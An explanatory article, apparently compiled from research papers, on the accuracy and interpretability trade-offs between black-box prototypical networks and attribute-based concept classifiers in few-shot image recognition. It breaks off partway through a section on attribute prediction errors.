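# Trade-offs between black-box accuracy and interpretable decisions in few-shot image recognition

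## What are few-shot recognition, black-box models and concept-based decisions?

Few-shot image recognition sorts images into classes that have only a few labelled examples, usually between one and ten per class. An ordinary image classifier may need thousands. In *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain that this many are often hard to get because people have to label the images, and because few images exist for some classes, such as rare species. A large network retrained on five photographs fits those five and little else, so few-shot methods first learn something general from other classes and then apply it to the new ones.

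Most of these methods compare images using learned features that have no agreed human meaning, and researchers call such a model a black box. Other methods base their decisions on concepts, which are properties that people can name and check in an image, such as "black forehead" or "has hooves". Black-box models have often been more accurate, though researchers disagree about whether this is inevitable.

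### Episodes and accuracy figures

Researchers divide a dataset's classes into three groups that do not overlap. The classifier trains on the base classes, which have many labelled images, and is tested on the novel classes, which are excluded from training. Developers use the validation classes to choose settings. One widely used dataset, CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Chen and colleagues split it at random into 100 base, 50 validation and 50 novel species.

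The test consists of many small tasks called episodes. In a 5-way 1-shot bird episode, a program draws five of the 50 novel species and one labelled photograph of each. These five photographs are the support set. The program then draws 16 more photographs per species, 80 in all, and withholds their labels. The classifier must assign each of these 80 photographs, called queries, to one of the five species. Guessing at random would be right 20% of the time. An "N-way K-shot" episode has N novel classes with K labelled images each, so a 5-way 5-shot episode has 25 support images.

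Accuracy on a single episode is weak evidence of how well a method performs, because the task is harder when the five species look alike. Researchers usually average over about 600 episodes and report the mean with a 95% confidence interval. If the accuracies of T episodes have standard deviation σ, the interval extends 1.96 · σ / √T to either side of the mean. In *Interpretable Few-shot Learning with Online Attribute Selection*, Zarei and Komeili (2022) measured 53.8 ± 0.9% on 5-way 1-shot bird episodes for a prototypical network, a standard black-box method described below. Assuming 600 episodes, σ was about 11 percentage points, so accuracy varied widely between episodes.

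The interval covers less uncertainty than it appears to, because the episodes reuse photographs. Six hundred such episodes require 51,000 photograph draws, but 50 species with about 60 photographs each supply only about 3,000 photographs, so each one appears about 17 times. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, point out that the interval describes how far the mean would move if someone drew new episodes from the same photographs. It leaves out the variation that new photographs would add. On 5-way 5-shot bird episodes, using features from a strong pretrained network, they measured 96.85 ± 0.28% accuracy in the usual way and 97.24 ± 1.88% when no photograph could appear twice. Their 1,770 test photographs allow at most 17 such episodes without reuse, which is closer than 600 to the amount of independent evidence in the dataset.

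As a partial remedy, Lafargue and colleagues recommend running two classifiers A and B on identical episodes and computing the interval for the difference. Episodes that are hard for one classifier tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

Comparisons across papers are less reliable. Cao, Brbić and Leskovec (2020), in *Concept Learners for Few-Shot Learning*, report 57.1% for a prototypical network on 5-way 1-shot bird episodes, 3.3 points above the figure from Zarei and Komeili and well outside the interval. Several things could account for this gap. *Few-Shot Classification with Feature Map Reconstruction Networks* (2020) notes that CUB has no official few-shot split, so research groups use the same 100/50/50 ratio but don't always divide the species the same way (its own method scored about the same on two of the splits).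 Chen and colleagues found that implementation details, such as whether training includes randomly cropped and flipped images, can make a baseline look much worse than it is. They also found that deeper networks shrink the differences between methods when base and novel classes are similar. A gap of two or three points therefore deserves little weight when the classifiers come from different papers, and more when they were compared on the same network and episodes.

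### The prototypical network

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, introduced the method that most of the concept-based classifiers discussed later build on or compare themselves with. A neural network f first turns each image x into a list of numbers f(x), called its embedding. In the original experiments the list had 64 numbers for handwritten characters and 1,600 for small colour photographs. The program then averages the embeddings of the K support images of each class j. This average is the prototype of the class:

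cⱼ = (1/K) · Σ f(xᵢ), summed over the K support images of class j

In a 1-shot episode the prototype is just the embedding of the one support image. The program embeds the query in the same way and measures its distance d to every prototype. Snell and colleagues used squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers, and found that it worked much better than the cosine similarity then in common use. Finally a softmax turns the negative distances into probabilities that add up to one:

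p(j | x) = exp(−d(f(x), cⱼ)) / Σₘ exp(−d(f(x), cₘ)), with m running over all N classes

Suppose a query lies at squared distances of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4 from the prototypes of five species. The formula gives the species probabilities of 59%, 22%, 8%, 8% and 3%, so the classifier predicts the first.

Only the network f learns. During training, the program draws practice episodes from the base classes and adjusts f to raise the probability of the correct class for each query (formally, it minimises −log p). After training, f stays fixed, and adding a new class requires only an average, which is why the method can work from a single photograph.

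The decision rule is easy to follow, but the model is still a black box because nobody can say what the individual numbers in an embedding stand for. Snell and colleagues show that with squared Euclidean distance the rule amounts to a linear classifier, with weights 2cⱼ and a constant −‖cⱼ‖² for each class. This lets anyone compute exactly how much the 37th number in the embedding contributed to a decision, but not what that number represents. The training objective depends only on distances, and rotating the whole embedding space leaves distances unchanged, so nothing in the objective ties a single coordinate to a property with a name.

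### Deciding through concepts

A concept bottleneck model puts named properties in the place of those unnamed coordinates. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe it as two functions in sequence. The first, g, predicts a value for each concept from the image. The second, h, computes the class from those values:

image x → concept values g(x) → class h(g(x))

The function h receives no other input. To classify birds, Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, as the concepts and a linear function for h. Training requires images labelled with both concepts and classes, but at test time the model predicts the concepts itself.

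Developers can train h on the true concept labels, independently of g, or train g first and then fit h to the values that g predicts. They can also train both at once on a weighted sum of the concept error and the class error. In joint training, the class error also affects the predicted concept values, which may shift away from what the labels mean if that improves the class prediction.

Before the idea had its current name, *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and colleagues, 2009) proposed using attributes to learn new objects from few or no visual examples. Other systems of that time used attributes to recognise faces and animals, but according to Koh and colleagues, networks trained directly from pixels to classes soon became more accurate. Bottlenecks remained more popular in few-shot settings, where concepts that many classes share might carry over to new ones.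 Cao and colleagues give the example of a person learning a new bird species, who already knows what a wing and a beak are and only has to notice how this bird's differ. The model of Koh and colleagues does not do few-shot recognition, because its h covers a fixed list of 200 species. A few-shot version has to build a new second step from each support set.

### Explanations made afterwards

Another approach keeps the black box unchanged and explains its output afterwards. The usual tool for images is a heatmap, which colours the regions that most influenced the output. Zarei and Komeili apply Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, to one learned feature of their bird classifier, and the colour falls on the bird's head. But a feature that responded to beak shape, beak colour or eye colour could produce much the same heatmap, because all three are in that small region. For the same query,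 the concept-based part of their classifier used "white eye", "black forehead" and "black crown", which a person can check against the photograph. Zarei and Komeili add that heatmaps are not guaranteed to reflect what the model computed, so even the location is uncertain.

Researchers can also search a trained black-box model for named concepts. Koh and colleagues did this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a concept from a network's internal features. On an ordinary bird classifier, the probes got 9.3% of concept values wrong, compared with 3.1 to 3.4% for the concept bottleneck models. The bird classifier's features contained some of the concept information, but it was less accessible than in a model trained to represent it.

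A model can predict concept values accurately without using them to make its decision. For example, a network can have separate outputs for the species and the attributes, both computed from the same hidden features. It might correctly output "black crown" beside the species name, but, as Koh and colleagues observe, changing that attribute would not change the predicted species. A concept bottleneck computes the species from the concept values, so changing a value that h uses changes the class scores.

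That guarantee applies only to the step from concepts to class. The step from pixels to concepts uses a neural network that is as hard to interpret as any other. A decision can therefore depend on a concept, such as "black crown", that the network detected but that is not in the picture.

### What few examples change

A prototype made from one photograph inherits that photograph's pose, lighting and background. Zarei and Komeili argue that errors are therefore more likely than in ordinary classification, and explanations more useful. Cao and colleagues also argue that predictions based on a few examples are hard to trust without an explanation. If an explanation shows that the classifier relied on a white eye, a person can check whether the image shows one.

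Restricting the decision to named concepts may also discard information. If two species share every listed attribute, even perfect attribute predictions cannot separate them, whatever other differences the photographs show. Wah and colleagues note that many sparrow species look nearly identical even to expert birdwatchers, and a list of colours and shapes may well omit the small differences between them. A black-box model can use any helpful regularity, named or not. In 2009, Farhadi and colleagues already allowed for both named properties, such as "spotty", and learned distinctions of the form "dogs have it but sheep do not". Later hybrids also combine named and unnamed features.

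### Four datasets with named attributes

Measuring any of this requires images with attribute labels, and much of the work uses four datasets. The dataset sizes below come from *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017), and the splits come from Zarei and Komeili.

| Dataset | Subject | Images | Classes | Attributes | Base / validation / novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Bird species | 11,788 | 200 | 312 | 100 / 50 / 50 |
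| SUN | Scenes | 14,340 | 717 | 102 | 580 / 65 / 72 |
| AWA | Animals | 37,322 | 50 | 85 | 30 / 10 / 10 |
| aPY | Objects and animals | 15,339 | 32 | 64 | 15 / 5 / 12 |

The labels also differ in kind. Crowd workers labelled each CUB photograph by answering 28 questions, and the 312 attributes are the possible answers (belly colour has 15). Wah and colleagues warn that such labels are more error-prone and subjective than species names. Koh and colleagues dealt with the noise by majority vote, so if most photographs of a species show black wings, every photograph of that species gets the label "black wings". AWA has labels only for whole classes, so every photograph of an animal carries the same attributes even when a tree hides the hooves. For SUN, Hays Lab's *SUN Attribute Database* (2011) provides three workers' judgements per image on matters such as materials, lighting and what people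 do in a place.

In aPY, the base and novel classes come from different image collections. RPI's *Attribute Datasets* lists bus, sofa and sheep among the classes in the first collection, and centaur, jet ski and mug among those in the second, which supplies the novel classes. Attributes learned on the base classes must therefore transfer to very different classes.

A classifier may also have seen a supposedly novel class during pretraining. Many classifiers start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and Caltech (2011) warns on the CUB download page that CUB and ImageNet share images. Xian and colleagues found that six of the ten test classes in the customary split of an earlier AWA version were among the ImageNet classes used for pretraining, and that every method they tried scored higher on such overlapping classes.

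The same caution applies to vision-language models, which several later classifiers use to predict concepts. These models are trained on images together with text, and CLIP, from 2021, is the standard example. They can score how well an image fits a phrase such as "a bird with a black forehead", even if nobody has labelled any images with that attribute.

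## How can a classifier decide by named attributes after seeing a few images?

A concept bottleneck model for a fixed list of species learns how much weight to give each attribute for each species, but one photograph of a new species is too little data to learn these weights. Zarei and Komeili's classifier avoids them by applying the decision rule of the prototypical network to predicted attribute values instead of an unnamed embedding. A bird photograph becomes 312 numbers, one for each CUB attribute. Adding a class still requires only averaging the numbers from its example images, and each number in the average corresponds to a named attribute.

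An attribute predictor network turns each image into attribute values, and a selector network then picks the attributes relevant to the current episode. The design also has an optional fallback to unnamed features, which is turned off for the results below.

### From pixels to attribute values

The predictor is a small convolutional network with four blocks that takes images of 84 × 84 pixels. Its last layer produces one value between 0 and 1 per attribute. It learns from the base classes, whose images have attribute labels. At test time, it predicts the attributes of both the support images and the queries, so neither needs attribute labels.

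Training minimises a weighted cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · [aᵢⱼ · log âᵢⱼ + (1 − aᵢⱼ) · log(1 − âᵢⱼ)]

Here i indexes the base-class images and j indexes the attributes. The label aᵢⱼ is 1 if image i has attribute j and 0 otherwise, and âᵢⱼ is the predicted value. Without the weights, this is ordinary cross-entropy, which is small when the prediction is close to the label and grows steeply as the prediction approaches the opposite label. The weight wᵢⱼ equals 1/nᵢⱼ, where nᵢⱼ is the number of attributes whose label for image i is the same as that of attribute j.

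Suppose a photograph shows 30 of the 312 attributes. Each of these 30 gets a weight of 1/30, and each of the 282 absent ones gets 1/282, so the present and absent attributes count equally as groups. Without the weights, a network that always answered "absent" would be right for 90% of the labels. When Zarei and Komeili tried the unweighted loss, their network predicted almost every attribute as absent. Tokmakov, Wang and Hebert (2018), in *Learning Compositional Representations for Few-Shot Recognition*, had the same problem on data where about 10% of the attributes were present in an average image. To address this, they trained on only a random sample of each image's absent attributes.

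The weighting also changes what a predicted value means. If every image has exactly 30 of the 312 attributes, the value that minimises the loss for an attribute with probability p of being present is

â = 282p / (282p + 30(1 − p))

An attribute with a 10% chance of being present should therefore get a value of about 0.51, and one with a 50% chance should get about 0.90. A value near 0.5 means that the attribute is about as likely as an average attribute, so the image gave little evidence either way. Anyone who reads "black forehead: 0.9" as 90% certainty will trust the explanation too much.

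The predictor trains for 100 passes through the base-class images, and its weights then stay fixed. This stage does not use species labels, so class errors cannot distort the attribute values as they can in joint training.

### Comparing classes attribute by attribute

Prototypes and class probabilities follow the formulas of the prototypical network, with â(x), the list of predicted attribute values, in place of the embedding f(x). Zarei and Komeili write d for a general distance function. With squared Euclidean distance, the comparison between any two classes splits exactly into one term per attribute:

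log[p(A | x) / p(B | x)] = d(â(x), B) − d(â(x), A) = Σⱼ [(âⱼ − Bⱼ)² − (âⱼ − Aⱼ)²]

Here A and B stand for the prototypes of the two classes as well as for their names. The sum is the margin of A over B, and each term is one attribute's share of it. Take an invented episode with two species and four attributes:

| Attribute | Query | Prototype A | Prototype B | Squared difference from A | Squared difference from B | Share of the margin |
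|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black forehead | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Yellow belly | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| White eye | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Striped wings | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| Total | | | | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

The distances are 0.19 and 0.89, so species A gets a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.70)) = 0.67. The classifier chooses A mainly because the bird lacks a yellow belly, and secondarily because it has a white eye. Black forehead has the highest value in the query but contributes almost nothing, since both species have one. An explanation that listed the most strongly detected attributes would put black forehead first and mislead the reader.

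Striped wings count against A because the query and prototype B both have a value of 0.5, which the distance formula treats as a perfect match, even though these values may only mean that the network could not detect the wings in either photograph. Without this attribute, the distances are 0.03 to A and 0.89 to B, the margin grows to 0.86, and the probability of A rises to 0.70.

Earlier concept-based few-shot classifiers could not break a decision down this far. In the method of Cao and colleagues, a concept is typically a part such as the wing, and each part has its own embedding space and prototypes. Their classifier can show that the wing was closer to species A than to species B, but the wing's embedding is again a list of unnamed numbers. Someone must also mark the parts in the query image. Earlier in 2022, Zarei and Komeili removed that requirement in *Interpretable Concept-based Prototypical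 Networks for Few-Shot Learning* by training a detector to find each of the 15 bird parts. They also weighted the parts, aiming to give more influence to those the detector found with high probability. On 5-way bird episodes, the weights raised accuracy from 77.2% to 78.6% at 5-shot. The 1-shot increase, from 57.6% to 57.9%, was within the error.

### Choosing attributes for each episode

Comparing all 312 attributes produces a list of terms longer than people want to read, and attributes that are irrelevant to the five species at hand add errors to the distance. Zarei and Komeili therefore train a selector that uses the support set to switch each attribute on or off for the whole episode.

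The selector receives the N class prototypes as a sequence. A bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a sequence forwards and backwards while updating a running summary, condenses them into one list of features. A further layer uses this list to compute the probability πⱼ of switching on each attribute j. At test time, the program keeps every attribute with πⱼ above one half.

Training is harder, because a switch that jumps between 0 and 1 gives no gradient, and without a gradient the network cannot learn which way to adjust πⱼ. The Gumbel-softmax method replaces the hard switch with a smooth random value:

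sⱼ = exp((log πⱼ + γⱼ)/τ) / [exp((log πⱼ + γⱼ)/τ) + exp((log(1 − πⱼ) + γ′ⱼ)/τ)]

The terms γⱼ and γ′ⱼ are random draws from the Gumbel distribution, and the temperature τ controls how close sⱼ comes to 0 or 1. As τ approaches zero, sⱼ becomes either 1, with probability πⱼ, or 0. If πⱼ = 0.7 and the two random terms are equal, sⱼ is 0.55 at τ = 4, near the midpoint, and 0.84 at τ = 0.5. During training, τ starts at 4 and halves every 12,500 episodes until it reaches 0.5, so the switches are soft at first and nearly binary for most of the 200,000 episodes.

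The values sⱼ then multiply both the query and the prototypes, so that an attribute with sⱼ = 0 drops out of the distance. The training objective is

L_sel = α · L_cls + η · Σⱼ |sⱼ|

L_cls is the sum of −log p(correct class) over the queries, computed with the selected attributes, and α is 1 throughout. The second term is an L1 penalty, which equals η times the number of attributes in use because the switches are binary. Keeping an attribute therefore reduces the total loss only if it lowers the classification loss by more than η.

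The selector uses only the support set, so all 80 queries in a bird episode share one list of attributes. A human reader has to learn the list only once, but the list cannot adapt to a query in which, say, the belly is out of view. The five species also have no natural order, but the LSTM is sensitive to the order of its inputs, so listing the same species differently could change the selection.

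Another weakness is that the selector is trained on episodes from the same base classes as the attribute predictor. The predictor is likely to be more accurate on these classes than on novel species, so the selector may learn to rely on attributes that are less dependable for them. Choosing the final version on validation classes, as Zarei and Komeili do, should partly reduce this risk.

### What selection does to accuracy

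Zarei and Komeili measured the selector's effect by comparing it with the same attribute predictor using all attributes. They also trained the selector with four values of the penalty η. The results for 5-way bird episodes are below, with the average number of attributes in use in brackets.

| Setting | No selector | η = 0 | η = 0.00001 | η = 0.0001 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-shot | 52.4% (312) | 56.3% (97) | 56.6% (94) | 55.9% (81) | 55.0% (44) |
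| 3-shot | 64.1% (312) | 66.7% (171) | 66.8% (155) | 66.3% (133) | 65.7% (67) |
| 5-shot | 69.5% (312) | 71.4% (219) | 71.4% (187) | 73.5% (149) | 70.2% (73) |

With one training image per class, the selector drops more than two thirds of the attributes even without a penalty, and accuracy rises by 3.9 points, which puts it within the range of four black-box methods on the same network. With the strongest penalty, it uses about 44 attributes, or one in seven, and is still 2.6 points more accurate than the version that uses all of them. For birds, then, selecting attributes gave shorter explanations and more accurate decisions than using all of them, at least down to about 44.

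Averaged over the three settings and without a penalty, selection added 2.8 points of accuracy on CUB, 1.8 on aPY, 1.2 on SUN and 0.4 on AWA. The AWA result may well be no gain, since the confidence intervals for single accuracies are 0.7 to 1 point on either side, and at 3-shot, accuracy there fell from 51.8% to 51.5%. Selection reliably shortened the list of attributes on all four datasets. With the strongest penalty at 1-shot, the selector used 26 of 64 attributes on aPY, 38 of 102 on SUN and 30 of 85 on AWA, and accuracy stayed within a point of the version without a selector.

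Small differences between the penalties deserve little attention, because each column of the table comes from a separately trained selector. The 73.5% at 5-shot, for example, is two points above its neighbour for no obvious reason.

An experiment by Zarei and Komeili suggests that the selector's attributes work better than a random short list. They kept a random tenth of the CUB attributes, about 31, for every episode. Deciding by attributes alone, the classifier reached 48.1% at 1-shot, compared with 55.0% when it used 44 selected attributes. The comparison is only a rough one, because the lists differ in length and the predictor's last block shrinks with the number of attributes.

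Part of the gain may come from removing redundant attributes. Many attributes are correlated, and each adds its own term to the distance, so a property that the dataset records under three names counts three times. A selector can switch off two of the three, which gives the property a more reasonable weight.

### Why fewer examples favour fewer attributes

Without a penalty, the classifier uses an average of 97 bird attributes at 1-shot, 171 at 3-shot and 219 at 5-shot. The number also rises with more shots on the other datasets. Zarei and Komeili interpret the use of fewer attributes when there are fewer images as a way of avoiding overfitting.

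Suppose the predicted value of an attribute varies between photographs of the same class with variance σ², because of pose, lighting and prediction errors. If two classes have the same average value, the attribute is useless for telling them apart, and its expected share of the margin is zero. In any one episode it still adds noise. When the variation follows a normal distribution and is independent between photographs, the variance of that share is

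8σ⁴/K + 4σ⁴/K²

A useless attribute adds noise to the margin with a variance of 12σ⁴ with one support image per class and 1.76σ⁴ with five, so the noise's standard deviation is 2.6 times as large with one image as with five. An attribute whose averages differ by δ between the classes adds δ² to the expected margin, regardless of the number of support images. A weakly informative attribute can therefore be worth including with five support images per class, which average out much of the noise in the prototypes, but harmful with only one.

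Black-box models show a similar effect. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (2019) trained prototypical networks with different numbers of support images and found that the number of independent directions accounting for most of the variation in their embeddings rose with the number of images. More examples let both kinds of model use more dimensions, but in the attribute-based classifier each extra dimension is also another attribute for a person to read.

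### Can a person take in 44 attributes?

With 44 attributes and five species, there are 220 prototype values, plus 44 for the query. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) studied how people cope with such lists. It recruited 125 participants online and gave each ten images. Some participants saw explanations built from 8, 16 or 32 concepts, marked which concepts were present in the image, and then guessed which of four classes the model had predicted. Others saw only example images of each class.

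| Explanation | Concepts recognised, of those present | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

People took more time with longer lists and overlooked more of what was in the picture. When participants chose among explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing how often each matched the model's output, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 and 6% preferred 64. The study recommends staying under 32. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) still uses that limit, and most of the explanations its method produces contain eight concepts or fewer.

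By this standard 44 attributes are too many, and the 219 that the selector keeps at 5-shot without a penalty are far too many. The study's participants had to judge every concept, though, whereas someone checking a bird classification could sort the attributes by their share of the margin and look only at the largest few. This works if those few account for most of the margin. But if, say, five attributes contribute 0.50 in favour of species A while 39 others each take away 0.01, the reader misses 0.39 of opposing evidence. The recognition figures are a concern even if the attributes are sorted. With only eight concepts, people still missed more than a quarter of those present, and the concept lists helped them predict the model's output hardly better than example images did.

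Stronger penalties can produce much shorter lists. For two AWA episodes, Zarei and Komeili raised η to 0.01, ten times the largest value in the main experiments. One list then contained the attributes small, hooves, paws, ocean and water, and the other contained hooves, vegetation, plains and water. Both are short enough for a person to check quickly. But ocean, water, vegetation and plains describe where an animal lives, and AWA assigns them to whole classes regardless of what a particular photograph shows. A readable list can therefore consist largely of background attributes, though it shows this more specifically than a heatmap over the animal's surroundings would.

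### Attributes as a training aid

Other researchers had used attribute labels in few-shot recognition before, but to train better features. The method of Tokmakov and colleagues is a good example. It starts from the idea that an image's embedding should be a sum of parts:

f(x) = Σ v_d + w(x), summed over the attributes d that are present in the image

Each attribute d has its own learned vector v_d, and the remainder w(x) covers what the attributes leave out. During training on the base classes, an extra loss term pulls the embedding towards the vectors of the attributes that are present and pushes it away from the others. For the novel classes, a new classifier learns directly from the embeddings of the few labelled images, without using the attribute vectors.

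This improved accuracy on novel classes. With one image per class and 100 novel bird species to choose from, the correct species was among the top five guesses 52.5% of the time, up from 46.1%. For 200 novel types of scene, the figure rose from 35.4% to 43.4%. Neither result is comparable with the 5-way accuracies above. On the base classes, which have plenty of training images, the gain was only 2.5 points for birds and 1 point for scenes. A random quarter of the 130 bird attributes worked almost as well as the full set.

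Training with attributes made the features somewhat easier to interpret. Tokmakov and colleagues checked each of the 512 units in the last layer of their scene network against a large collection of labelled concepts. They found that 169 units matched a concept in the ordinary network and 333 did in the attribute-trained one. The final classifier still uses the 179 units without a match. A person who asked why it chose one species over another would get the contributions of several hundred features, many of them unnamed, and could not tell how much of the decision went through the remainder w(x).

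The remainder is useful, however. Tokmakov and colleagues also tried a version without it, in which the attribute vectors alone had to add up to the embedding. This version slightly improved accuracy on birds but lowered it on scenes, where the attribute list is less complete. Zarei and Komeili's classifier has no equivalent of w(x), because it measures distances only in the space of named attributes. It loses any information w(x) would have held, but named attributes account for its entire margin.

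When Tokmakov and colleagues put a prototypical network on top of their attribute-trained features, its 1-shot score on birds fell from 43.2% to 41.5%, and its 5-shot score rose only from 67.8% to 68.4%. They got larger gains with a classifier that compares directions instead of distances. Features that improve one decision rule do not necessarily improve another, so the success of attributes as a training aid did not guarantee that deciding by attribute distances would work.

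### Selecting concepts per task since 2025

Later methods use parts of this design, mostly without human attribute labels. *Interpretable Few-Shot Image Classification via Prototypical Concept-Guided Mixture of LoRA Experts* (Ji, Wei and colleagues, 2025) has the most similar task. Its classifier also averages concept values over the support images and compares queries with these averages in N-way K-shot episodes. Its concepts are visual patterns that the network learns by itself and finds by comparing each image region with a set of learned vectors. At 5-way 5-shot, it improved on other models with built-in explanations by a relative 4.2 to 8.7%. A person can see which regions match a pattern but has to work out what the pattern is, and the method does not select a subset of concepts for each episode.

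Several groups work on how to choose the concepts. In *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a language model proposes concepts and revises them according to how well they work on a few labelled samples. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten everyday object classes, the process stopped after four rounds with nine concepts. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou and colleagues, 2025) makes the concept list replaceable. One network generates the decision weights from a description of each concept, and a modified softmax sets the weights of irrelevant concepts to zero. The model can take on unseen concepts after one more pass through the training data. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) arranges concepts in a tree and describes an image by a path from the root, so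 that a specific concept comes with the general ones above it. It reports higher few-shot accuracy than all the interpretable methods it was compared with.

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) has the most elaborate selection procedure. It starts from thousands of unnamed patterns found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild an embedding from a small number of reusable components. In each round, it finds the images on which the patterns selected so far reproduce the output of a black-box teacher classifier worst, and adds the pattern that best explains the difference. It names the patterns last, using automated tests whose results a person should check.

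The final classifier works with any number of concepts from the top of the list. During training, the program repeatedly blanks out all concepts after a random position, so the classifier learns to use only those that remain. At test time, the program adds concepts one at a time and stops once the classifier is confident enough. In Stammer and colleagues' examples, the classifier needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence for a gorilla and three for a boxer dog, but 14 to reach 95% for a difficult photograph of a polar bear. This adapts the explanation to each image, which Zarei and Komeili's selector cannot do.

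Stammer and colleagues also compared their procedure with random selection, a comparison missing from the bird experiments. Averaged over six image datasets, their full procedure used 145 concepts and came within 0.4 points of the teacher's accuracy, while random selection used 231 and fell 2.1 points short. Here too, careful selection both shortened the lists and improved accuracy. The number of concepts needed varied by task. For three of the datasets, 27 or fewer were enough to reach 90% of the classifier's own full accuracy, but images of skin lesions took 135.

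These savings depend on a full labelled training set, which a few-shot episode does not offer. The procedure first trains the teacher on that set, then repeatedly compares the two models on it. Five photographs would give it almost nothing to compare. It also selects concepts by how well they agree with the teacher, so if the teacher recognises an animal by its background, the chosen concepts will reproduce that mistake.

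## Does deciding by named concepts have to cost accuracy?

Many researchers believe it does. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes an influential 2001 statement by the statistician Leo Breiman that accuracy generally requires more complex methods. Breiman called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. A review article, *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, similarly holds that models people can read are inadequate for many real problems. It cites an argument that doctors should use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

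In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. In a project on electrical failures in New York, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them led to larger improvements.

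These examples use structured data, in which each input already has a meaning, such as a person's age. Rudin makes her strongest claim for such data and acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, take neither side. They point out that people usually judge the supposed trade-off by impression, and propose measuring it.

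### Why a simple and accurate model might exist

Rudin's theoretical argument is that a simple model with nearly the best accuracy is likely to exist if the Rashomon set is large. This set contains all models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. A large set probably includes whole neighbourhoods of similar functions, and a neighbourhood around a complicated curve also contains smoother curves close to it. Some of these may be simple enough to understand, although finding one may take a lot of computation.

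The argument depends on there being a large set of models that perform about equally well. In 2018 Rudin attributed this to finite data, because a limited dataset isn't enough to distinguish between many different models. In 2025 she put more weight on noise, meaning that the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. Noise makes complex models generalise worse, so analysts tend to choose simpler ones, and a larger share of these perform about equally well.

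This argument is weakest for images. Rudin classes computer vision as non-noisy, because the correct label for a photograph of a chair is always "chair". She writes that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in such problems, and that very complex neural networks currently dominate them.

Few-shot episodes have very little data. Countless classifiers would label five support photographs correctly, but most of them would label the query images differently from one another. So even if many models fit the support set, there may not be many that are accurate on new images.

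*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents what it describes as the first method for approximating a Rashomon set in computer vision, where earlier methods covered yes-or-no classification of tabular data. A Rashomon set is defined relative to one type of model, here an interpretable one, so even a large set would not show that its members match the best black box.

Rudin also gives an example from vision, a network that stores parts of training images as prototypes. To classify a bird, it adds up weighted similarities between regions of the photograph and these stored parts. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes researchers built them from. The explanation might show that the bird's head resembles a particular clay-colored sparrow's, but a person has to work out whether the resemblance lies in colour, shape or markings. The result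 supports the claim that image models can gain some interpretability with little loss of accuracy. It doesn't establish this for decisions based on named properties, which can lose accuracy in several ways.

### Concepts that leave something out

A concept predictor computes its values C = g(X) from the image X. Any rule h that classifies by C is also a rule that classifies by X, namely h(g(X)). The best possible rule based on the concepts therefore cannot be more accurate than the best possible rule based on the image:

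E[max_y p(y | C)] ≤ E[max_y p(y | X)]

Each side is the accuracy of always choosing the most probable class y, averaged over images. Similarly, the data processing inequality in information theory, I(C; Y) ≤ I(X; Y), means that the concept values C cannot contain more information about the class Y than the image X does.

Suppose two of the five species in an episode share every listed attribute. A classifier with perfect attribute values gets the other three right every time and these two half the time, so its accuracy is 80%. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, argue that listing every concept a task needs is often infeasible, and that concept-based models are then inevitably less accurate than black-box models.

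The inequality sets the same upper limit for a black box, because its unnamed embedding is also computed from the image. The difference comes from training, where a black-box network can adjust its embedding to keep anything that separates the base classes, while an attribute predictor is trained to output the labelled attributes. If the attributes retain everything relevant to the class, the two sides of the inequality are equal and no information about the class is lost at this step.

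### Concept values that are wrong

A complete list of attributes helps only if the classifier can detect them. Zarei and Komeili measured how often their attribute predictor agreed with the labels on images of novel classes:

| Dataset | Absent attributes | Present attributes | All attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 76.7% | 78.8% | 76.9% |
| aPY | 85.9% | 62.2% | 82.9% |
| SUN | 85.2% | 80.1% | 84.9% |
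| AWA | 77.4% | 71.4% | 74.9% |

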